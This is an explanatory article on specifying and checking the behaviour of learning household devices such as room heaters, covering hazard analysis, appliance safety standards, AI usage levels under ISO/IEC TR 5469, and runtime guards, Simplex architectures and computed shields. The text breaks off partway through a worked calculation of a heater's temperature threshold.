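# Specifying and checking intended behaviour for AI in devices that cannot be talked to

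## Devices that act without being spoken to

Many household devices, commonly thermostats, room heaters, beds, smoke alarms and robot mowers, now contain software that senses something about a home, predicts what people will want and acts on the prediction. Most of them give the people nearby no way to ask a question or say what they want. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can type what was wrong with it, while someone who wakes up in a cold bedroom can turn a dial or unplug the device. One owner of an Eight Sleep bed unplugged it during an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds*.

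Specifying the behaviour of a device that acts without being spoken to means writing down what it should aim for and what it must never do. Checking that behaviour means testing the device before sale and watching how it behaves in real homes afterwards. An electric room heater raises most of the difficulties and is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Once round the loop

Some bedroom wall heaters have a dial, an off switch, a motion sensor and a thermostat that learns a schedule. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/1103* (2024), which has applied to room heaters since July 2025, defines "self-learning" as a function that records how people use the heater and programmes warm and cool periods from the pattern. It also defines "presence detection", which lowers the target temperature when the sensor detects nobody in the room, and "adaptive start", which predicts when to begin heating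 so that the room is warm on time.

The regulation's efficiency formula gives fixed electric heaters a small credit for self-learning. The manufacturer can claim it only if the function is active when the heater goes on sale and after a factory reset. So manufacturers have a reason to ship heaters with learning switched on, before any user has asked for it.

The heater goes round four steps, over and over:

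1. **Sensing.** It is ten to six on a January morning. The thermometer reads 16 °C and the motion sensor last registered movement at 23:10. Apart from the clock and the dial position, that is all the heater has to go on. Nothing in it measures comfort, and the motion sensor registers movement, which is a poor stand-in for people.

2. **Estimating.** The *controller*, meaning the software that decides what the heater does, turns those readings into guesses about things no sensor measures: whether anyone is in the room, when they will want it warm, how fast this particular room heats up.

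3. **Deciding.** The learned schedule calls for 20 °C at seven. That target is the *setpoint*. The controller works out when to start.

4. **Acting.** A relay closes and current flows through the heating element. The element is the *actuator*, the part that changes the world. The room warms, the thermometer gives a new reading, and the loop begins again.

The heater's start time can be calculated. Suppose the element gives 1,500 W, the room loses 50 W for every degree it is warmer than outdoors, and warming the room by one degree takes 150 Wh. At full power, the room's temperature approaches a limit 1,500/50 = 30 degrees above the outdoor temperature, with a time constant of 150/50 = 3 hours. If it is 0 °C outside, warming the room from 16 to 20 °C takes 3 × ln((30 − 16)/(30 − 20)), or about one hour, so the heater should switch on at six to reach 20 °C by seven. At −5 °C, it needs about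 an hour and three quarters. At −10 °C, the limit is 20 °C, so the room gets close to the target but never reaches it.

A self-learning heater can use thermometer readings to correct a bad estimate of the physics within a morning or two, which makes the physics easier to get right than guesses about people, which get no such correction. The regulation defines the setpoint as "the desired temperature set by the user", but the heater's software fills in most of the setpoints by guessing what somebody would have chosen.

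*Lessons From An Adaptive House* describes a home near Boulder, Colorado, that Mozer, Dodier and colleagues built decades ago to control its own heating, lighting and hot water. Its software kept knowledge of the inhabitants' schedules, their comfort preferences, and the behaviour of the equipment and building in three separate parts. An error in any of these parts could leave a bedroom cold, and the occupant would have no way to tell which one was at fault.

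The house also needed an *objective*, the quantity a controller tries to maximize or minimize. Here it was the combined cost of energy and discomfort. For the lighting, the designers priced electricity at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and charged 1 cent of discomfort for each light that someone adjusted by hand. They chose this exchange rate themselves, and it made one manual adjustment count as much as running the 1,500 W heater for five and a half minutes.

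### What an occupant can convey

An *occupant* is anyone who lives with the device's effects, whether or not they bought it or have its app. An occupant of the bedroom can communicate with the heater in five ways, including doing nothing, which counts as communication when the device learns.

| What the occupant does | What reaches the controller | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the dial from 20 to 22 °C | A new number and the time | Tonight or every night? Cold, ill, or just back from a run in the rain? |
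| Switches the heater off | "Off" and the time | Too hot, too dear, too noisy, going out, a smell of burning |
| Unplugs it | Nothing, and later a gap that looks like a power cut | Everything |
| Leaves the room | An absence of movement | Gone for five minutes or a fortnight, or still there and reading |
| Does nothing | Nothing | Content, asleep, away, resigned, or unaware that the dial is there |

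A user can convey only the temperature through a thermostat's dial when the full request is "Keep it at 22 tonight, my son has a fever, and forget about it tomorrow." The user cannot use it to convey the period, the reason or the instruction not to learn from the episode.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a way to make the comparison exact by treating each human act as a choice from a set of options. What the act reveals then depends on what else the person could have done. A dial that runs from 16 to 24 °C in half-degree steps offers 17 options. Switching the machine off is a choice between only two, "off" and letting it carry on, and Jeon and colleagues call it "a very sparse signal". With language, the options are all the instructions the person might have given, so what they left unsaid is also informative. A robot that hears "Do not go into the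 water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

Adding more settings to the dial would not help much, because each setting specifies a temperature but not how long the occupant wants it. Suppose the software starts with two equally probable explanations for a turn to 22 °C: the occupant wants 22 °C every evening, or wants it only tonight. Both explanations predict the same turn, so they remain equally probable after it. The software can only tell them apart by observing further evenings, and if the heater acts on the wrong one in the meantime, it disturbs someone's sleep or wastes electricity.

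An experiment in *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) provides evidence that showing and telling differ in this way. In 164 pairs of people, one player, the learner, collected coloured shapes of unknown value. Between rounds a teacher, who could see the values, either typed messages or played the same round while the learner watched. When both players could see the colours and shapes, messages helped less than one might expect, with average scores of 100 for messages and 98 for demonstrations. But learners who got messages gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape, while those who watched leaned towards a cruder rule that circles of any colour were good.

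The experimenters then hid the colours and shapes from the teachers. Teaching by demonstration remained effective, with players scoring 105, but the score for players taught by messages fell to 59, the same as for players with no teacher.

The heater does not fit either of these results well. Its occupant feels a draught on the neck while its thermometer measures the air next to the wall, so they have different information about the room, and adding a microphone would not by itself fix that. Unlike the teachers in the game, who were trying to teach, a person who turns a dial at midnight is trying to get warm and is not giving a careful demonstration.

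An app that only adds more settings does not change much. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes the choices for one current product. The owner can let the thermostat change the schedule automatically, have it suggest changes, turn the learning off, or erase what it has learned. Suggestions are a real improvement because the owner sees a change before it happens, but the owner can only accept or reject them. Google's instructions describe no way to add a condition such as "only when my mother is staying", or to ask why the bedroom was cold on Thursday. A setup screen also has the drawback that one person fills it in, once, before anyone has lived with the device.

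### Whose intentions

"Intended behaviour" also leaves open whose intentions count. The buyer of a heater may want a low bill, while a partner wants a warm bedroom and a guest wants to know where the dial is. The installer, who picks the initial settings, wants to avoid a return visit. The manufacturer wants a good efficiency rating and few returns. If the electricity company can control the heater, it wants less load at six in the evening, when the children are in the bath. The heater also affects the neighbours behind the wall and a pet sleeping against the grille, who have no way to influence its settings.

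*Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) distinguishes people who own and control the devices in a home but live elsewhere, such as landlords, from residents who have no administrative control over them. Research on cameras and microphones has produced similar lists of the people around a device. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) separates visitors, people who live in the home such as tenants and family, and uninvolved people such as neighbours and passers-by. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) adds domestic workers, who often spend their day among devices they have no authority to change. These lists apply almost unchanged to devices such as heaters, although the studies concern data collection and a heater affects the people around it more directly.

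People notice the problem when someone shows it to them. Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the Future*, showed 32 people slides of an imaginary self-running home and recorded the discussion. The participants had little interest in how the house worked, but wanted to know what it was doing, why, and on whose behalf. One worried that a house might order the spare part that suited the washing machine's maker. Another pointed out that people in managed housing already live with such decisions, because others can put solar panels on their roof without asking. The participants were university staff and visitors to a technology festival, so the workshops show which worries come up but are weak evidence of how common they are.

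No formula settles these conflicts. Jeon and colleagues note that letting a machine adapt to its users takes control away from its designers, which may be welcome in a home robot but not in a safety-critical system. A heater is partly both, so the occupants can reasonably decide how warm the bedroom is, but nobody should be able to train the heater to let its grille get scorching hot.

### Three ways to go wrong

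A device can cause harm because it breaks, without anyone intending the harm or disagreeing about preferences. In June 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced the recall of about 255,000 small tower heaters. According to CPSC's *Vornado Air Recalls SRTH Small Room Tower Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* (2026), the fan blade can come off the motor shaft. The fan then slows or stops, the inside of the heater melts, and the melted parts can catch fire if the thermal cut-off or fuse does not act in time. The company had 32 reports of overheating, including eight fires.

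A device can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. Suppose the bedroom heater's specification tells it to lower the setpoint to 16 °C after thirty minutes without movement. A baby falls asleep at seven and lies still. At half past seven the heating element switches off, and because there is frost outside, the room cools from 20 to 16 °C in about forty minutes. Every component has worked, so a tester who compared the heater with its specification would pass it.

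**It learned the wrong thing.** Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* describes how its older learning thermostats change their schedules. After about the first week, two similar changes are enough. If they are made on two weekdays in a row, the thermostat applies the change to all weekdays, and if they are made on a Friday and Saturday, it applies the change to all seven days. Suppose the bedroom heater follows this rule and its occupant has flu. On Monday and Tuesday night she turns the dial up from 18 to 23 °C. By Wednesday she is better, but the heater still goes to 23 °C that night, using about 2 kWh more over eight hours than it would have at 18 °C. The rule ran as written and the dial readings were accurate, but the heater wrongly treated two unusual nights as her normal preference.

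The flu case is worth separating from wrong specifications, even though somebody specified the learning rule, because the fault may exist in a single bedroom. A wrong specification is the same in every unit sold, and an engineer can find it on paper, whereas a wrongly learned schedule appears only after particular people have lived with the heater for a while.

An observer cannot always tell a failure from intended behaviour by watching the device. CPSC's *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2024) covers about 99,400 heaters that "can turn on without user input". A heater with adaptive start also turns on without user input on winter mornings, by design. Whether the behaviour is a defect depends on what the designers specified and on what is in front of the heater at the time. The European Commission distinguishes heaters by type and says that portable ones with visibly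 glowing elements should only be operated by hand, because the hot element could touch something flammable.

### The order of the work

Limits come first. A *limit* is a condition the device must never break, even when breaking it would serve the device's objective. A maximum temperature for the grille is one example. Designers identify limits by listing harms, many of them taken from safety standards. They then give particular parts the job of preventing particular harms. Such a part is called a *safety function*, and the thermal cut-off in the tower heater is one. Where software makes the decisions, a *guard* between the controller and the actuator blocks or replaces any action that would break a limit. The guard is a simple component that engineers can check thoroughly. Designers also choose a *safe state*, which the device enters when something is wrong. For a heater this is usually off,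 but turning the heater off can lead to burst pipes in an empty house in January, and the EU regulation defines a frost protection mode that holds a room at about 7 °C.

The goal comes next, because the heater can trade comfort against cost only within the limits. Learning comes after the goal and uses *implicit feedback*, evidence about what people want that comes from behaviour they did not mean as an instruction. Learning may change setpoints and times but never limits. Some of what the heater learns will be wrong, so the designers have to provide for correction, above all for the *override*, an occupant's manual change to what the device is doing. They must decide how long an override lasts and whether the heater should learn from it at all.

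Testing before release covers all of these parts together, including schedules that no unit has learned yet. After release, the work shifts to auditing what the *fleet* does (all the units of one product in use, usually running the same software) and acting on incident reports. This stage can last a long time. For example, shops had been selling the tower heater with the loose fan blade since August 2013.

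## Listing the harms and setting hard limits

Designers start with a *hazard analysis*, in which they list the ways a device could hurt people or damage property and decide what to do about each one.

The vocabulary comes from *functional safety*, the branch of engineering that deals with the parts of a machine that must work correctly to keep people safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, collects the main definitions. *Harm* means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. If a toddler burns a hand on the heater's hot grille, the grille is the hazard and the burn is the harm.

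### From harms to limits

Designers can find the harms by working out what would happen if each of the actuator's actions occurred at the wrong time, lasted too long or never occurred. The heater's element can only be on or off, so there are few cases to check. If it stays on too long, it can cause a fire, burn someone or overheat the room. If it comes on at the wrong time, it may run in an empty house with a towel over the grille. If it never comes on, the pipes can freeze, which designers could easily miss if they considered only the dangers of heat. The list has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so it must include the towel over the grille even if the manual forbids it.

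Designers then rate each harm by severity and likelihood. The tower heater recall described earlier involved eight reported fires among about 255,000 heaters sold over almost thirteen years, which puts the likelihood of fire at roughly one in 32,000. An owner could reasonably ignore those odds, but a manufacturer with a million heaters in use should expect about 31 fires at the same rate, and more if some owners never reported theirs.

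It is safer to require a safety function for every harm that could kill someone than to rank harms by multiplying a severity score by a likelihood score. That common shortcut can give a rare death the same score as frequent chilly evenings. Likelihood is better used only to decide how reliable each safety function must be.

Each harm then needs a limit on something the device controls. "No power reaches the element when the air is above 26 °C" is a better limit than "The bedroom never gets warmer than 26 °C", which a hot afternoon can break while the heater is off. The heater can meet the first limit in any weather, and a tester can check it with a thermometer and a power meter. "The pipes never freeze" is also a poor limit, because no electric heater can prevent freezing during a power cut.

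The last two steps are choosing the safe state and assigning a safety function. The table below shows all the steps for the bedroom heater. The temperatures are illustrative and do not come from a standard. "Rare" means that fewer than one heater in 10,000 causes the harm over its life, and "occasional" means up to one in 100. Only the fire rating has any supporting data.

| Harm | Severity and likelihood | Limit | Safe state | Safety function |
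|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, after the fan stalls or a towel covers the grille | Could kill; rare | No power when the inside of the casing is above 120 °C | Off until someone resets it by hand | Thermal cut-off that works without software |
| Burns from touching the grille | Serious injury; occasional | No power when the grille is above 60 °C | Off until the grille cools | Sensor on the grille with its own switch |
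| A sleeping infant overheats because a relay has stuck closed | Could kill; rare | No power when the air is above 26 °C | Off until the room cools | Second thermostat with its own relay |
| The house freezes and pipes burst | Costly damage, danger to frail occupants; occasional | Element on whenever the air is below 7 °C | Heating at half power | Frost thermostat separate from the learned schedule |
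| The heater starts in an empty home and sets fire to something left against it | Could kill neighbours; rare | No start by schedule or app after 24 hours without movement | Off, except for frost heating | Timer that the motion sensor resets |

The infant needs a separate thermostat because the relay can stick closed. On a mild night, with 10 °C outside, a 1,500 W element that never switches off would eventually bring this room to 40 °C. Starting from 20 °C, the air would pass 26 °C after 3 × ln(20/14) hours, or a little over an hour. The controller could detect the rise and repeatedly command "off", but the relay would not open. The heater also cannot detect an infant, so the limit has to apply every night, even for an adult who would be happy at 27 °C.

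The frost limit conflicts with the limit on unattended starts, because pipes are most likely to freeze in an empty house in January. The table therefore allows frost heating to run unattended at half power. At 750 W, the heater can keep the room 15 degrees warmer than outdoors, so the room stays at 7 °C when it is −8 °C outside and above freezing until the outdoor temperature drops to −15 °C. A heater for northern Finland, where winters get colder than that, would need a different compromise.

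Inherently safe design is preferred to safety functions as a way to reduce risk. The IEC 61508 series, the general functional safety standard behind these definitions, ranks it first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. For the infant, an inherently safe design might use a 750 W element. If the relay stuck when it was 10 °C outside, the room would settle at 25 °C and never reach the limit. But the same heater could not get the room above 10 °C on a −5 °C night, so the designers would probably keep the larger element and add the second thermostat. A printed warning, the last option, does not protect someone who cannot read it or move away.

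### When "off" is the dangerous state

"Off" is an obvious safe state for many machines, such as saws, but not for a heating control in winter, as owners of the Nest Learning Thermostat discovered in January 2016. NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold* carries a New York Times report by Nick Bilton, who owned one. Bilton had set it to 70 °F (21 °C) for the night. A crying baby woke the family at four in the morning, the baby's room was at 64 °F (18 °C), and the thermostat was off.

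Nest's co-founder, Matt Rogers, told Bilton that a December software update had introduced a bug that took about two weeks to appear. The bug drained the thermostat's battery until the device shut down, according to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016). eWeek's *Nest Issues Update to Fix Thermostat Glitches* (2016) reported that Nest then sent out a second update, which a spokesman expected to help the "vast majority" of affected customers.

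For some of the others, the repair took nine steps. They had to take the thermostat off the wall, charge it by USB cable for 15 minutes, put it back, press a series of buttons and charge it for at least another hour. Someone two hours' drive from their freezing weekend home could do none of this.

It is unclear how many homes went cold. Bilton wrote of an "untold number" of customers, while Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, described Bilton as one of "a select few". MacSurfer's *Nest thermostat bug leaves users cold* reports that Nest gave no figure, and also mentions users whose thermostats heated the house unexpectedly. Nobody seems to have confirmed that the same bug caused the heating, but if it did, designers could not have solved the problem just by changing the default from "off" to "on".

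The running example shows roughly how much time an occupant has if the heater fails. With the bedroom at 20 °C and the outside air at −5 °C, the simple model predicts that the room would reach 7 °C after about two hours and ten minutes, and 0 °C after just under five hours. A real house would cool more slowly because its walls and furniture store heat, but a family away for a week would still come back to burst pipes.

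A great advantage of "off" as a safe state is that nothing has to work for the device to stay off. Holding the bedroom at 7 °C on that night, by contrast, takes 600 W and a working thermometer, relay and heating element. The frost thermostat should therefore depend as little as possible on the battery, software updates and anything else used by the part whose failure it covers. Bilton mentions a San Francisco man who had a similar problem two months earlier and bought a mechanical thermostat for about $25. Such a thermostat, set to 7 °C and connected alongside the learning thermostat, could have turned on the heating whatever the December update did.

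The wiring also determines which harm takes priority. Designers connect a fire cut-off in series with the heating element, so that it can always stop the current. They connect a frost thermostat in parallel with the ordinary one, so that either can start the heating, but both sit behind the fire cut-off. If the cut-off trips in freezing weather, the house may freeze and a pipe may burst, which the designers accept because a fire would be worse.

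### What the appliance standards require

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover most of this subject for household products. IEC 60335-1 applies to the whole appliance, and IEC 60730-1 applies to the automatic controls inside it.

IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1, sets the general requirements, and a separate "part 2" for each type of appliance adds to or changes some of them. The general part covers reasonably foreseeable hazards to everyone in and around the home, but it generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance or people who cannot use it safely without supervision or instruction. A manufacturer should therefore include the toddler at the heater's grille in its own list of harms, whether or not the part 2 for room heaters covers the case.

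Annex R covers software that the appliance relies on for protection, including measures against faults such as corrupted memory or a stopped processor clock. The sixth edition extended it to the management of software for external communication and added Annex U, which contains cybersecurity requirements for appliances that communicate through public networks. Annex U covers both unauthorised access and failed transmissions. For the heater, these might be a stranger switching it on at night and an owner's "off" command getting lost when the Wi-Fi drops.

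IEC's amendment *Household and similar electrical appliances* (October 2025) adds definitions that matter for a heater that learns. *Safety-related software* is software that implements safety functions. *Partitioning* splits the software into modules with defined interfaces, and *software separation* keeps different functions apart, interacting only through those interfaces. If one chip runs both the learned schedule and a software cut-off, a bug in the schedule code could overwrite the memory that holds the cut-off's 120 °C threshold, and nobody would notice until the heater overheated. To prevent this, the manufacturer can use two physically separate processors, or one processor with separate routines, dedicated memory, and timing and error checks.

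Europe adopts the 60335 series with its own changes. The series covers about 136 appliance types, according to CEN-CENELEC's *50 Years of CENELEC/TC 61 Keeping Household Appliances Safe*. In mid-2026 a European amendment to Part 1 was still at the final vote, with publication expected by the end of the year. The amendment addresses restrictions the European Commission raised about the previous edition.

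The October 2025 amendment also replaces references to the 2013 version of the controls standard with the current one, IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022). This standard sorts control functions into three classes, which a test laboratory's guide, Intertek's *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), explains:

- **Class A** functions are those that nobody relies on for safety. A room thermostat is a typical example, and so is a timer for a lamp.
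- **Class B** functions prevent fire, electric shock or injury, and must still do so after a single fault. The heater's thermal cut-off belongs here, as does the lock that keeps a washing machine's door shut while the drum spins.
- **Class C** functions prevent special hazards such as explosions, and have to tolerate a second fault as well. The control that shuts off the gas when a boiler's flame goes out is one.

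To evaluate a Class B function, engineers list how each part of the circuit could fail and trace what would happen next. They then deliberately create some of those faults to check the analysis. They also expose the control to electromagnetic interference. If the function uses software, they review how the manufacturer writes the software, tests it and manages new versions.

Each function in a product has its own class, so the heater contains a Class B cut-off and a Class A learned schedule. Class A functions need no functional safety evaluation. A thermostat like Nest's would ordinarily be Class A too, in which case the review of software changes would not have applied to the December update. A function's class depends on someone first noticing that the function matters for safety, but Intertek points out that IEC 60730-1 does not explicitly require a hazard or risk assessment. The standard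 for the particular product or the law may require one.

### Where AI is allowed to sit

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. The AI can be part of the safety function, for example a neural network that decides when the heater is dangerously hot. It can also control the equipment while a conventional safety function protects people from that equipment. Finally, engineers can use AI as a tool while developing safety functions.

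It sorts these uses into six levels. The heater examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Heater example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to make its decisions | A neural network cuts the power when it predicts a fire |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without making its decisions | A learned model checks the cut-off's sensor for wear |
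| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | A learning program derives the cut-off's fixed trip rule |
| B2 | Used only in development, where the function cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps engineers develop a sensor diagnostic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned schedule makes the cut-off trip more often |
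| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A learned schedule runs on its own chip, within fixed bounds |

A second scale classifies the technology by whether existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it. They are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can supplement them with other known methods. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product can contain more than one class. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

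The report gives no acceptable route for Class III technology at levels A1 to C. All three classes are acceptable at Level D, because the conventional safety function provides the protection. The AI may learn only during development at levels A1 to C, but may continue learning in use at Level D. The report's introduction justifies this limit on the grounds that a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. It can also overemphasise common data and overlook rare but critical conditions, as a bedroom heater might if it learned from a thousand ordinary nights and only one at −15 °C.

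A self-learning heater that follows the report therefore has to reach Level D, which requires more than leaving the cut-off unchanged. The report's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the cut-off fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If a simple thermostat overheats the casing once in ten years, the cut-off will fail on average once in 10,000 years. If the learned schedule runs the element so hard that the casing overheats ten times a year, the cut-off will fail on average once in 100 years, even though it is the same cut-off. To claim Level D, the designers would have to limit what the schedule can request, for example by capping the time at full power.

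Specialists can disagree about whether a system is Level C or Level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. An AI forecasts how a leak will spread and shows the forecast to human operators, while an independent conventional system shuts everything down if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. The paper classifies the AI as Level D. The shutdown is independent, but the forecast is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, so it changes how often the safety system has to act. On the report's own example, that looks like Level C. The difference matters because, as the paper notes, Level D permits models that update while in use, although its own design leaves this out.

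Using AI inside the safety function is even harder to justify. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical applications. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, argues in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk, but that one day they might have to explain why they left out an AI that would have prevented the accident. The heater clearly doesn't need AI in its safety function, because a cheap thermal cut-off already prevents overheating and engineers can test it fully, but a robot mower that has to recognise a sleeping hedgehog has no such alternative.

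TR 5469 offers guidance and is not a standard that a product can pass. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance from a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. Part 3 will contain worked examples. ISO/IEC's project page for Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues described the specification as still under development and found no existing standard on the subject.

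### What the standards leave out

These standards are about injury, fire and electric shock, and have little to do with whether a device does what the occupants want. The heater that let the bedroom cool to 16 °C because a sleeping baby lay still would probably meet them, and so would the one that kept heating to 23 °C after its user recovered from flu. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that belongs with testing, comes closer because it deals with functions that are unsafe because they perform poorly, even when nothing has broken. But it is also about safety, so it would not cover a heater that wastes a night's electricity without hurting anyone.

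Cold is hard to classify as a safety hazard. IEC 61508 includes damage to property in its definition of harm, so burst pipes count. Intertek's list of hazards for the controls standard covers fire, electric shock, injury and special hazards such as explosion, but not water damage. A manufacturer could reasonably treat frost protection as a comfort feature in Class A, and nobody would then test whether it survives a flat battery or a bad update.

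The narrow scope makes sense because a laboratory can measure the temperature of a grille, and the result means the same in every home. Whether a bedroom is comfortable depends on who sleeps there, so a laboratory can't measure it without knowing that, and a standard that required 20 °C would be wrong for many people. The narrow scope does harm mainly when a buyer or manufacturer takes a safety certificate as evidence that the device behaves as intended. The bedroom heater, for example, could hold the room at 8 °C all winter without breaking any of the limits in its table.

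## Enforcing the limits while the device runs

A written limit protects people only if part of the device enforces it. In a device that learns, the guard does this by predicting whether each action the controller proposes could break a limit. If the learned schedule calls for full power at 21 °C, the guard passes the command to the relay. At 25 °C it might cut the command to half power, and at 25.5 °C it would keep the relay open.

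The guard can be much simpler than the controller because it only has to calculate how hot the room could get in the next few minutes, while a learned schedule has to estimate when people will wake up. Engineers can check the guard's calculation completely, which they cannot do for a schedule that changes every week. They also don't need to understand the schedule. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes guards that treat the controller as a black box and intervene only if the controller would otherwise break the rule.

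*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) sorts a machine's states into three groups. *Operational states* are the ones it needs to do its job, *mishap states* involve injury or damage, and *hazardous states* lie between the two. The *safety margin* is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. If the bedroom heater normally works up to 24 °C and 26 °C counts as a mishap, the margin is 2 °C, and the guard has to act within it.

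### Fixed cut-outs

The simplest guard is a fixed cut-out, such as the thermal fuse in a heater. It melts at a set temperature and needs no model of the room to predict danger, because the designers made that prediction when they chose the melting point.

The bumper switch on a robot mower is another fixed cut-out. It stops the motors when the shell touches something, so it works only if the first touch is harmless. If the mower moves at 0.4 m/s and takes half a second to stop its wheels and blade, it could travel up to 20 cm after the touch, so the blade has to sit more than 20 cm from the edge of the shell.

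A cut-out can only turn things off. If it works by melting a fuse, the heater stays off until someone repairs it, which is reasonable after a near-fire but a poor response to a scheduling bug on a freezing night.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The *Simplex architecture* keeps the device working after a fault by switching to a simpler controller. Sha and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute for factories and defence systems, where a faulty software change could be very expensive. They describe a line manager who refused to install a proven improvement because the last change to the code had stopped production.

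A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well, a simple safety controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches from one to the other. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The safety controller can perform worse than the complex one as long as it keeps the system safe. Sha and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's oxygen masks, which are less comfortable than a pressurised cabin but also keep the passengers alive.

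For the bedroom heater, the learned schedule would be the complex controller, and a plain thermostat set to 18 °C would be the safety controller. If the schedule fails, the thermostat keeps the room habitable.

The hard part is deciding when to switch, because the safety controller must still have time to prevent the harm. Suppose it is −5 °C outside, the schedule has wrongly left the heating off, and the heating element takes six minutes to warm up. At 7 °C the room loses about 0.4 °C in that time, so the monitor has to switch at about 7.4 °C to keep the room above the 7 °C frost limit.

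*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual approach, in which engineers verify the safety controller, the monitor and the switch, but not the complex controller. This works only if a fault in the complex controller cannot spread. Sha and colleagues give each module its own memory and suggest running the safety controller at a higher priority, so that an endless loop in the other code cannot take all the processor's time. They built a demonstration in which a computer balanced a pole while audience members put bugs of their choice into the software. The pole stayed under control, although their report gives no measurements.

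Simplex also introduces updates in stages. A new version first runs alongside the old one, which stays in control until the new version's output has settled. This process might not have caught the Nest bug described earlier, which took about two weeks to appear.

A household device also needs a way to return control to its learned controller after the simple controller has taken over. In the traditional design, the simple controller stays in control permanently, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. A single false alarm in October would then leave the owner without learned scheduling all winter. Their version returns control to the learned controller and retrains it based on what went wrong. For the heater, a sensible condition for returning control might be an hour of normal readings.

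Some monitors also switch when the device lacks information. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory fleet of small cars that sometimes collided because the camera system got their positions wrong. In Crenshaw's Simplex version, the camera system also reports its confidence, and the cars stop when their positions are uncertain. A mower could likewise stop when it loses its position.

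### Computing a shield from a rule

For a rule that involves timing or several conditions at once, designers may miss a case if they choose the thresholds by hand. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, let a program compute the guard instead. They call the result a *shield*. The method has five steps:

1. Write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". Software translates the rule into a diagram of states, one of which means that the device has broken the rule.
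2. Write a coarse model of which readings can follow each action. It may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do.
3. Combine the two into a game. On each turn the environment picks any reading the model allows, and then the device picks an action. The device loses if it ever breaks the rule.
4. Find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the device can always avoid losing. The program starts with every state that obeys the rule. It then strikes out any state in which some reading would leave the device with no action leading to a surviving state, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
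5. While the device runs, allow exactly those actions that keep it inside the winning region.

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, up to 2 litres a second flow in, and there may be no outflow. The valve must also hold each position for at least three seconds to limit wear, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100 before it can close again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that is not written in the rule. The program computed the shield from a game with 602 states in less than a second.

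The shield can sit before the learner, where it lists the safe actions, or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices. The second arrangement also works on a controller that has finished learning. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds enforce the rule and block no more than the model requires. In their simulations, which included the tank, a car and a submarine game, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

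The proof holds only while the world behaves as the model allows. If a reading contradicts the model, the device counts as having won the game, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### The heater's threshold

The heater's rule is simple enough to work out by hand. The heater must not power its element when the air is above 26 °C. A thermostat that switched off at exactly 26 °C would comply, but the hot casing would keep warming the room. The guard should therefore enforce a stricter rule that the heater's own heat never takes the air past 26 °C.

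Suppose the guard makes a decision every three minutes. In that time a 1,500 W element delivers 75 Wh. The room needs 150 Wh to warm by 1 °C, so one "on" step adds at most 0.5 °C, even if no heat escapes. Suppose also that the element and casing can store 90 Wh, which can warm the room by at most 0.6 °C after switch-off.

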